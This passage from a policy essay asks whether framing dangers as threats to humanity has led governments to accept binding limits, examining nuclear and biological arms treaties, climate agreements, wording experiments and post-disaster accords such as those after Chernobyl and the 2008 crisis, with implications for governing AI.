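The order of the steps gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse even if its leaders had shared Baruch's fear. They would have had to open their mines and laboratories and stop their work while the Americans still had bombs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Soviet leaders valued an arms race at 0, a completed plan at 10, and being left without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs at −20. If p is the chance that the Americans would keep their promise, signing had an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), which is better than an arms race only when p is above two-thirds.

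More alarm about the bomb might double the value of a completed plan to 20, and the Soviets would then sign at any p above one-half. But alarm also makes being at the mercy of the only nuclear power more frightening. If that outcome becomes twice as bad, at −40, the threshold returns to two-thirds. A warning that makes the weapon seem twice as terrible may therefore not make a deal more likely, because the Soviets would still lack a reason to trust the other side.

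Soviet leaders had little reason to believe it. Research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy* finds that they saw the plan as an attempt to secure the American lead. This fits Sears's theory well, because each side feared the other more than it feared the bomb.

The political scientist Florian Rabitz offers an explanation that does not depend on how the danger was described. When a technology is new, strong agreements are very hard to reach because states are unsure how it will help or harm them, and some have far more of it than others. The problem eases as the technology matures, but by then industries and armed forces depend on it, so states agree on less than they could have. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and nobody knew how important it would become. By the 1960s both superpowers had large arsenals, and the treaties they signed left those arsenals intact. Rabitz's argument and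 Sears's both fit the failure of 1946, but Rabitz's also explains why the later agreements were partial.

BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of work by several writers, includes the argument that a sense of crisis makes otherwise unrealistic proposals acceptable. A government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did offer, on paper, to hand it over, which is hard to imagine in a calmer year. This is modest evidence that fear makes governments willing to discuss a wider range of proposals, though in this case it did not make them willing to sign a wider range.

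### The ban on biological weapons

In 1968 Britain suggested negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, on which talks had stalled. The decisive step came outside the negotiations, when President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did.

The military case for keeping biological weapons was weak. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are also cheap, so continued American research might have shown poorer countries how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. Giving them up was popular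 at a time when the government faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Nixon publicly warned that biological weapons could cause "global epidemics" and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", so the case cannot meet the strict condition that nobody had framed the risk as an emergency. But his decision came from a staff review of about six months, and the military findings were enough to justify it without any appeal to humanity's survival. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The treaty therefore required little change from the United States, which had already stopped its biological weapons program.

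The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

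The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends this definition because it covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972. But an accuser has to prove what a laboratory intends, and NTI calls the resulting lack of verification the treaty's critical weakness. The convention has no inspection body. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that states suspecting a violation are supposed to consult each other. They can also complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

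The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Defectors began to expose the programme in 1989, which the treaty's procedures had not done, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

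In *Nathan Sears*, an appreciation of Sears's work, Haydn Belfield (2023) asks whether the convention should count as a success. He notes that the Soviet programme was the largest in history and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise. Governments have still not agreed on inspections. The United States rejected a proposed verification method partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets, and in August 2025 a working group in Geneva was still drafting recommendations, according to Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*.

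The treaty also complicates the contrast between national and humanity securitization. Thinking about the national interest led Washington to restraint but Moscow to a secret arms programme. The two governments differed mainly in how useful they thought the weapons were and how far they trusted each other. Lewis-Jones argues that the security of humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, which describes the American decision fairly well.

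### The test ban after the Cuban missile crisis

Among treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty best supports the case for alarm. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than ten months later, on 5 August 1963, they and Britain signed the treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Evidence from before the treaty suggests that the scare affected the leaders themselves. On the day the crisis ended, President Kennedy wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that they should give priority to a test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

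The idea of a test ban was much older than the crisis. Fallout had worried the public since 1954, when an American test at Bikini contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Formal talks began in 1958 and got stuck on underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out and banned only the other kinds, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

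The United States and Britain had proposed a treaty on much the same terms in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis therefore does not explain the treaty's terms, though it may explain why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 what he had refused a year earlier. His quarrel with China was also coming to a head that month, which gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. Both probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

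The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to restrain weapons development, because both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have helped two frightened leaders finish a deal that their officials had already designed, but they finished only the part that restricted their weapons programmes least.

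### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China became the fifth country to have them in October 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had formed what Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership" against further spread. Serious negotiations opened in Geneva in 1965.

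Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had already tested a nuclear weapon promised not to pass the technology on, and the others promised not to acquire weapons. The IAEA would check that civilian nuclear material was not used for weapons. In return, the states without weapons got help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no timetable.

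Fear of a world with twenty-five nuclear powers was clearly one motive for the treaty. But acting on that fear also served the superpowers' national interests, because each preferred a world in which few others had the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it away from West Germany. The superpowers' main commitment was very shallow, since they promised not to give away something they wanted to keep. The treaty demanded more of countries such as Sweden and West Germany, which had the industry to build a bomb and gave up the option. These countries bargained for years over inspections and access to reactors, much as governments do over trade.

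The treaty also has some means of enforcement. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions, as Wasil and colleagues recount. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

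Alarm about nuclear war was common throughout the Cold War, including the many years when negotiators agreed on nothing, so alarm alone cannot explain why this treaty succeeded. The overlap between American and Soviet interests explains it better, and alarm may have helped each government notice that overlap sooner.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears hoped that governments would learn to treat humanity's survival as their first concern. Hobson and Corry doubt that anyone can simply put humanity in the nation's place. Humanity has no government, so some group has to announce what threatens it and what people must give up. They fear that this group will be "a global security elite" and that the interests of the strongest states will be treated as everyone's. They point to a long history of violence in the name of civilisation, often against people whom the powerful did not count as fully human.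 They also suspect that people who use the language of security, which developed around sovereign states, will keep looking for an enemy and letting a sovereign decide when the rules no longer apply.

Sears accepted part of this. In 2020 he told Belfield that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in his effort to create a single humanity.

The nuclear record partly supports the criticism. Baruch presented his plan in the name of mankind, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects everyone to some degree, but it also gives five states a legal status that no other state can acquire. Such suspicion makes agreement harder, so the criticism matters even to someone who cares only about reducing the danger. However, weaker states can also speak for humanity. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty prohibiting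 nuclear weapons, citing the catastrophic consequences for all humanity, though no nuclear power took part.

### When every success counts as securitized

Sears's successes are all cases in which somebody persuaded states that humanity was in danger. This does not show that binding limits need an emergency, because the circularity in his verdict on ozone affects the whole list. If a sufficient response is part of his definition of success, every danger that gets one counts as a case of successful macrosecuritization, and no treaty could be a counterexample.

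Scholars disagree about these cases. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) holds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded so far, whereas Sears counts the effort against their spread as at least a partial success. Belfield doubts the biological weapons case because the Soviet Union cheated. But Soviet cheating after 1972 is evidence about how well the treaty worked, and only weak evidence about whether governments had accepted an emergency beforehand.

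The choice of episodes adds a separate difficulty, because every one involves an attempt to present something as a threat to humanity. Comparing them can show when these appeals work, but finding out whether states ever agree to limits without such an appeal would require including dangers that governments handled quietly. Belfield suggests adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. They did so largely because each expected the other to answer new defences by building more missiles, an argument about national interest that both could accept.

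A sufficient response is also different from a binding limit. Sears counts nuclear winter as a success although no treaty deals with it specifically. He counts the prohibition of nuclear weapons as a failure because the states that joined the 2017 treaty, though bound by it, had no nuclear weapons to give up.

None of this defeats Sears's main argument, which is about why great powers fail. Historians can test it without looking at how the negotiations ended, by using letters and minutes to tell whether leaders were more afraid of the bomb or of each other. For atomic energy, the evidence supports it, since the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, with the help of spies in the American programme, before Baruch spoke. Biological weapons fit the theory less well. The American government gave them up largely because it had better ways to defend the nation, which is the reasoning Sears expected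 to make restraint fail.

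## Climate change: emergency language and the limits that followed

Climate change is the best available test of whether emergency framing is enough to produce binding limits. Scientists, politicians and UN officials have called it a threat to survival for almost forty years, and increasingly often. Over the same period, governments have mostly accepted looser limits on their total emissions, which suggests that such language is not enough.

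### What leaders said and what bound them

| Period | How prominent people described the danger | What bound governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | A conference in Toronto warned of effects second only to nuclear war | From the 1992 convention, duties to report emissions but no numerical limits |
| 1997–2006 | Security language was only beginning to spread at the UN | Kyoto's caps on industrial countries, agreed in 1997 and in force from 2005 |
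| 2007–2014 | The Security Council held its first debates on climate | The same caps until 2012, then a second round covering fewer countries |
| 2015–2024 | National governments declared emergencies, and the UN Secretary-General spoke of "collective suicide" | From Paris, duties to set targets and report on them, but no duty to meet them |
| 2025–2026 | The International Court of Justice called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" | The same duties, without the United States |

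More than 180 countries signed the 1992 convention. According to Sunstein, it set no numerical limits because the United States resisted them. Five years later, at Kyoto, the industrial countries agreed to bring their combined emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008 to 2012. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7 percent and the European Union by 8 percent, while Australia, Norway and Iceland could emit more than in 1990. China and India had no caps. The treaty had no trade measures against countries that missed their targets.

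Many of the caps demanded little. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions when its emissions had already fallen by about 30 percent along with its economy. Germany agreed to an 8 percent cut after the collapse of East German industry had already cut its emissions by 10 percent. Every country that kept a cap for 2008 to 2012 met it, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere, although Sunstein had still expected in 2007 that most EU countries would miss their targets. Downs and his colleagues warned against reading this kind of compliance record as success. Canada, whose emissions had risen far above its cap, withdrew in 2011, and its environment minister said that staying would have cost nearly 14 billion Canadian dollars. The second round of caps, for 2013 to 2020, formally took effect on the last day of 2020.

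The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, so a security framing that succeeded there could have mattered a great deal. Britain convened the Council's first climate debate in April 2007, and China, Russia and many developing countries objected that the Council was the wrong place for the subject. In February 2021 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, told the Council that climate change would drive radicalisation and send "huddled masses" to other countries' borders (McLaren and Corry, 2023, *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*). That December, Russia vetoed a climate resolution that twelve of the fifteen members had voted for. The resolution would have asked the UN to consider climate in its work on preventing conflict, but it would not have limited any country's emissions.

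Summits followed a similar course. Before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, warned of catastrophe and said there was no plan B. Governments left with a short political accord and voluntary pledges. The 2015 Paris Agreement is a treaty, and every party must submit a national target and report on it, but parties have no obligation to achieve their targets, according to a United Nations legal note. In the last hours at Paris, American officials noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, which might have required the Senate's consent. The hosts changed the word to "should" and presented this as a technical correction. In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, Bodansky (2016) defends this kind of compromise, arguing that states can respond to binding obligations by staying out or promising less.

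In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments have limited freedom to choose their targets under the Paris Agreement, which must reflect the highest ambition they can manage. The opinion is not binding, but national courts may rely on it. In January 2026 the second American withdrawal from the agreement took effect, and President Trump ordered the country out of the 1992 climate convention too.

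At the COP31 summit in Antalya that November, governments could not agree even on a closing political statement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text. They add that governments failed to agree on guidance about what national targets should contain. About 80 countries did sign up to a voluntary goal of getting 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

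Loud and persistent warnings do not reliably produce binding limits. Despite such warnings, world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. The warnings may not be necessary either, since governments agreed to the only caps on countries' total emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, ten years before the Security Council first discussed climate change. But Kyoto is a weak counterexample, because its caps were lenient for many of the countries that met them and the country facing the largest cost refused to join.

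### Why Washington refused Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would harm the American economy or set no commitments for developing countries on the same timetable. Vice President Al Gore had written in 1992 that rescuing the environment should become civilisation's central organising principle. After Kyoto, however, he said the administration would not ask the Senate to ratify the treaty until developing countries participated meaningfully.

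Sunstein explains the refusal using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. In 1990 dollars, Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it benefits of $12 billion, a net loss of $313 billion. If the United States had complied alone, it would have paid the same and gained roughly nothing. The ozone treaty, by contrast, was projected to bring it a net gain of more than $3.5 trillion.

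The benefits were small mainly because the treaty would have reduced warming so little. Nordhaus and Boyer expected a reduction of 0.03°C by 2100. The effect was small because the treaty did not limit emissions from China and India, its caps were only slightly below 1990 levels, and past emissions would continue to warm the planet.

This is why more alarming rhetoric would probably not have helped. A climate treaty's value to a country is roughly the harm that each degree of warming does to it, multiplied by the warming that the treaty prevents. Alarm raises only the estimate of harm. If American officials had come to believe that warming was ten times as harmful as they had estimated, Kyoto would have been worth about $120 billion to them, still far less than its cost. It would have broken even only if they had believed warming was 27 times as harmful. On these figures, the United States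 was below the lower threshold in the worked example, below which even mutual restraint leaves a country worse off.

The numbers are contestable, and Sunstein uses them to show how the treaty looked at the time rather than to endorse them. Nordhaus and Boyer's own estimates of the American cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration predicted that petrol would cost only 4 to 6 cents more per gallon, but its Department of Energy expected electricity prices to rise by 20 to 86 percent. Giving more weight to future generations would make the benefits much larger.

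The estimates also leave out the possibility that a poor first treaty leads to a better one, as happened after the ozone treaty's first cut. A government that expected this could reasonably have accepted a loss on Kyoto itself. The Senate wanted to see the developing countries' commitments first, and those countries refused to make any.

### The greenhouse gases that governments did cap

Governments treated one group of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), much more strictly. HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but many trap heat thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over about thirty years. The schedules bind rich and poor countries alike, and a ban on trading HFCs with countries outside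 the agreement begins in 2033. The US Senate, which never voted on ratifying Kyoto, approved the Kigali amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022.

Emergency language was part of the Kigali negotiations. That July, John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told negotiators their work was as important as the fight against Islamic State. But leaders used similar language about carbon dioxide, so the language cannot explain why they capped HFCs and not carbon dioxide. Chemical companies already had substitutes for HFCs, and American producers lobbied for the amendment. The ozone treaty also had a fund and trade rules, and its members were used to tightening its schedules. The climate talks need consensus for almost everything, because governments have never adopted a voting rule. Coal, oil and gas are also far harder to replace than a refrigerant, although cheap solar power and batteries have narrowed the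 gap.

### Whether alarm kept climate on the agenda

People who defend security language often credit it with keeping the attention of presidents and prime ministers, rather than with producing a treaty. Without it, they argue, these leaders might have left climate change to their environment ministers. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, a student essay that is mostly critical of such language, reports this view, citing the political scientist Claire Dupont. On this account, security language contributed to every major agreement from 1992 to Paris by keeping climate change high on the agenda. There is some support for the general mechanism. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) cites research finding that policy often changes when people come to see an issue as more important relative to others.

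According to the essay, security language began spreading at the UN in the early 2000s, too late to have helped produce the 1992 and 1997 treaties. Earlier warnings, such as the one from Toronto, may have helped with those. Security language could have helped bring nearly every government into the Paris Agreement, though that treaty let each government choose its own target.

Europe provides better evidence for the modest claim that alarm helps. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and by the end of June the government had made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. The European Parliament made a similar declaration that November. In 2021 the EU passed a law requiring a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030, and it later tightened the binding targets for individual member states. But much of this was already under way. British ministers had asked their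 official advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, and EU members had accepted binding national targets in 2009. Alarm probably made governments move faster and further where they already had the institutions to bind themselves.

Elsewhere, an emergency declaration could have very little effect. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. Eighteen national governments had declared climate emergencies by August 2022, according to the E-International Relations essay. McLaren and Corry point out that none of these declarations led to measures like carbon rationing, whereas fear of terrorism led governments to expand surveillance and send armies abroad.

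Someone who thinks emergency framing is sufficient could argue that climate change was never really securitized, because governments used emergency language without accepting what it implied. That may be true, but the argument is circular if drastic action is the only proof of acceptance. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether to use emergency framing.

### Experiments on "crisis" and "emergency"

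Many campaigners assume that stronger words make people care more. Young (2025) recounts in *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action* that the Guardian changed its style guide in 2019 to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" to "climate change", which it considered too passive.

Researchers have tested the assumption by giving randomly chosen groups the same material with different wording. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020) used a telephone survey, and *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) used mock news tweets. *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) and *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues) compared longer lists of terms.

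| Experiment | Participants | Terms compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and Bayrak | 1,892 in Taiwan | "Climate change" and "climate crisis" | No significant difference on any of 13 questions |
| Feldman and Hart | 2,333 | "Climate change", "crisis" and "emergency" | No effect on fear, hope, support for policy or intended political action |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | 5,137 in the United States | Five, including "crisis" and "emergency" | No more sense of urgency from "crisis" or "emergency" |
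| Goldwert and colleagues | 6,132 in 63 countries, then 1,601 in the United States | Ten in all | 74 percent and 57 percent willing to act, whatever the term |

These samples are large enough that a big effect would have shown up. The largest effect in Taiwan was a correlation of 0.04, so the label accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The stronger words sometimes did slightly worse. The National Observer (2024) reported that about 70 percent of participants in the American experiment were concerned about "climate change" and 65 percent about a "crisis" or "emergency". Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues found that people responded less to terms they didn't know. Feldman and Hart found that "emergency" made news stories a little less credible.

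Hung and Bayrak also report a backlash in some groups. Men who heard "climate crisis" said they discussed the subject less often. These findings deserve some caution because the researchers compared ten subgroups on 13 questions each and found eight significant differences, when chance alone would produce six or seven. The three results for men are in the same direction and may be real, but the result for people with fatalistic views is based on 81 respondents.

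Explicit appeals to national security have had more effect on some audiences. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* reports an American experiment that tested three security messages. The one about energy dependence had the strongest effect, making Republicans more concerned about climate and Democrats less concerned. In *A Call to Arms for Climate Change?*, a security message from members of the armed forces persuaded some sceptics, perhaps because the audience trusted the messengers.

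The largest test of this kind found that such gains and losses roughly cancel out. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12,325 people in six European countries. Half read an introduction about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need for secure energy. The others read about floods, droughts and the need to limit climate change. Everyone then rated the same three EU policies, such as nearly doubling the share of renewable energy. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.79 after the energy text and 4.76 after the climate text, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. The climate text raised support among people who considered climate the most important crisis and lowered it among those most worried about the economy or immigration. Because both texts described a crisis, the experiment cannot show how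 either would compare with a text that didn't.

### What a survey of citizens can show about treaties

None of these experiments tests emergency framing in the full sense. Changing one word in a question does not convey that ordinary bargaining must give way, and most participants had already been hearing about climate change for years. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) also raises the possibility that years of exposure to emergency language might affect people differently from a single tweet.

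Survey respondents also don't negotiate treaties. Their answers can show whether voters would tolerate a policy, which matters to any government that has to win elections, but not what ministers believe about the danger or whether they trust other governments to keep their word. Even wide public support may not decide the outcome. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty however popular it is. In a 2024 survey of 77 countries, 80 percent of respondents wanted stronger climate commitments, according to CRC Research, but two years later their governments could not agree on a closing statement in Antalya. The same limits apply to experiments on how to describe the risks of AI.

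The experiments are good evidence that a change of vocabulary will not win over the public, but weak evidence about whether fear would lead a cabinet to sign a treaty it would otherwise refuse.

### When climate policy becomes the threat

Opponents of limits can also use emergency framing. McLaren and Corry argue that politicians in rich countries increasingly treat responses to climate change, rather than its effects, as the danger, and say that a "way of life" that depends on fossil fuels needs protecting. An early example came at the 1992 Rio summit, where President George H. W. Bush's administration held that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation".

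McLaren and Corry's main evidence is about the treatment of protesters and migrants. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than thirty bills to restrict protest, many with direct support from oil and gas companies. Britain's Public Order Act of 2023 made it a crime for protesters to interfere with roads, airports or oil and gas facilities, after a home secretary accused environmental activists of "undermining our way of life and our freedoms". McLaren and Corry also cite an estimate that the largest emitters spend 2.3 times as much on arming their borders as on climate finance.

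This shows that governments use security measures against some climate activists, but less clearly that they see climate policy itself as an existential threat. A government might punish people for blocking a motorway whatever their cause, and the British measures were also a response to Black Lives Matter protests. Britain kept its net-zero law while it passed them.

A later American case fits the argument better. On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency and directed agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, including oil, gas and coal. He ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement the same day. No American president had declared a national emergency over climate change, despite more than thirty years of warnings.

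McLaren and Corry expect this kind of security thinking to favour technologies that don't require people to change their habits, especially solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Governments could present it as a response to an emergency without asking anyone to burn less fuel. But carbon dioxide would keep accumulating in the air, the oceans would keep becoming more acidic, and temperatures would rise very fast if the cooling suddenly stopped.

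## Agreements made after disasters: Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19

Climate warnings mostly concern future harm, so governments can put off acting on them. A disaster that has already happened may be harder to ignore. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British policy institute Chatham House, used this idea to make the strongest current case that binding rules on AI will have to wait for a crisis.

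### How a crisis might break a deadlock

They argue that in the politics of AI, the United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want rules, and companies know far more about their models than regulators do. A "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock, could change this. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and a few officials would gain the authority to bypass people who could normally veto a decision. Doing nothing would start to look worse than cooperating. The opportunity would be brief, because attention moves on and the old interests regroup.

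Wilkinson and her colleagues don't want a crisis, and they accept that some crises lead to no agreement. They think agreement is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. They therefore advise governments to draft treaties and "red lines" now, give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set up private channels between rival governments.

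They cite Chernobyl as a precedent and study the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 in detail. The table shows what governments adopted after each of these events and after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

| Shock | International text | Time from shock to text | Legal force | What existed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Treaties | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
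| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Treaty, with peer review | Voluntary safety standards |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Basel III | 27 months | None until governments write it into national law | Two earlier Basel accords |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration | Almost 4 years | None | The Convention on Nuclear Safety |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | None of its own | – | – | Voluntary norms from 2015 |
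| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | A treaty, but not yet in force | Binding health regulations from 2005 |

### Five months after Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not officially tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the Chernobyl explosion for two days, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe. On 21 May 1986 the agency's board decided to have two treaties drafted. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. Governments adopted them on 26 September. The treaty on notifying other states of accidents took effect a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states.

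Earlier work made this speed possible. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the United States spent 1981 to 1984 trying to interest other governments in a treaty on emergency response. Many governments thought a treaty would intrude on national matters and preferred voluntary guidelines. IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) recommended reporting any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The 1986 treaty uses almost the same words. Chernobyl persuaded governments to make the rule binding, but experts had already worked out much of its content. This is good evidence for preparing drafts before a disaster.

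The duties are light. A country that has an accident must tell its neighbours when and where it happened and what escaped. France and Italy objected that the country itself would judge whether a release was significant, and could therefore delay notification, as the Soviets had. American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require calculations that nobody could do in the first hours. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, as most of the nuclear-armed states had wanted. The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, lets a state that receives a request for help decide whether to give it and on what terms.

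A later episode gives some support to France and Italy's position. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a faint cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any release. Even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have argued that it had no duty to report it, because the levels reaching other countries were harmless.

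Neither treaty makes reactors safer. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards, backed by inspections. The United States and many other countries thought these would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and do little good. Voluntary standards had existed since the 1970s, but in a 1983 survey only nine governments said they had officially endorsed them or used them as requirements. The agency's director general thought some of the standards could become binding, but GAO found no specific proposal to make them so.

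### Peer review and unsafe reactors

Negotiators turned to accident prevention in the 1990s, after the fall of communism exposed the condition of ageing reactors in eastern Europe. In *International convention on nuclear safety*, Jankowitsch and Flakus, two agency officials, describe seven meetings of experts between May 1992 and February 1994. The experts wanted a treaty with an "incentive character" that would encourage improvement through reports and mutual criticism. Each party must license and inspect its civilian nuclear plants, and the parties review each other's reports at least every three years. NTI points out that the treaty has no verification provisions.

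Article 6 comes closest to a binding limit. A government that cannot bring an old plant up to standard should plan to shut it down "as soon as practically possible". But the government may consider the country's energy needs and the social and economic effects when deciding the timing, which leaves room for a long delay.

Financial help and the prospect of EU membership did more to close the worst plants. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last working reactor in December 2000 under a deal with the G7 countries and the European Commission that promised financial help. Lithuania shut two reactors of the same general type, in 2004 and 2009, because the EU had made closure a condition of joining. Other governments lacked that kind of influence, and they could not keep out another country's radiation the way they can ban its airlines when they distrust its aviation regulator.

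After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to strengthen its safety requirements. In 2015 the parties instead adopted a joint declaration that needed no ratification and was not legally binding, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. Governments declined to accept a new obligation even though they had a recent disaster, a treaty with regular meetings and a specific amendment to discuss, which is much of what Wilkinson and her colleagues recommend preparing. The harm was concentrated in Japan, so the case did not meet the condition that all major powers suffer alike, though few disasters will meet it.

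### Tougher rules for banks

The financial crisis produced the deepest changes. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, central banks and finance ministries rescued other banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and regulators, then published new standards in December 2010.

Basel III's most important rule sets how much of a bank's money must come from its shareholders, who absorb losses first. It raised the minimum from 2 percent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, to 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent. A bank with 100 billion in risk-weighted assets that loses 3 billion is insolvent if its shareholders have put in only 2 billion, but survives if they have put in 7 billion. The previous accord, finished in calmer times in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how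 much capital they needed. This contrast suggests that the crisis made regulators stricter.

But the standards are not treaty law, and governments decide whether and when to write them into their own rules. The committee agreed on the final part of Basel III in December 2017. The EU began applying most of it in January 2025, Britain postponed it until 2027, and the United States had not adopted it by the end of 2025. Basel III therefore does not show that a crisis leads states to accept a binding limit. It also does not meet the first condition for a test case, because it concerns banking rather than a dangerous technology.

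According to Wilkinson and colleagues, governments responded as they did to the 2008 crisis because it hit every major economy at once, regulators understood how it spread, and the institutions already existed. Governments had set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank failed. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

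### WannaCry and the norms that came before it

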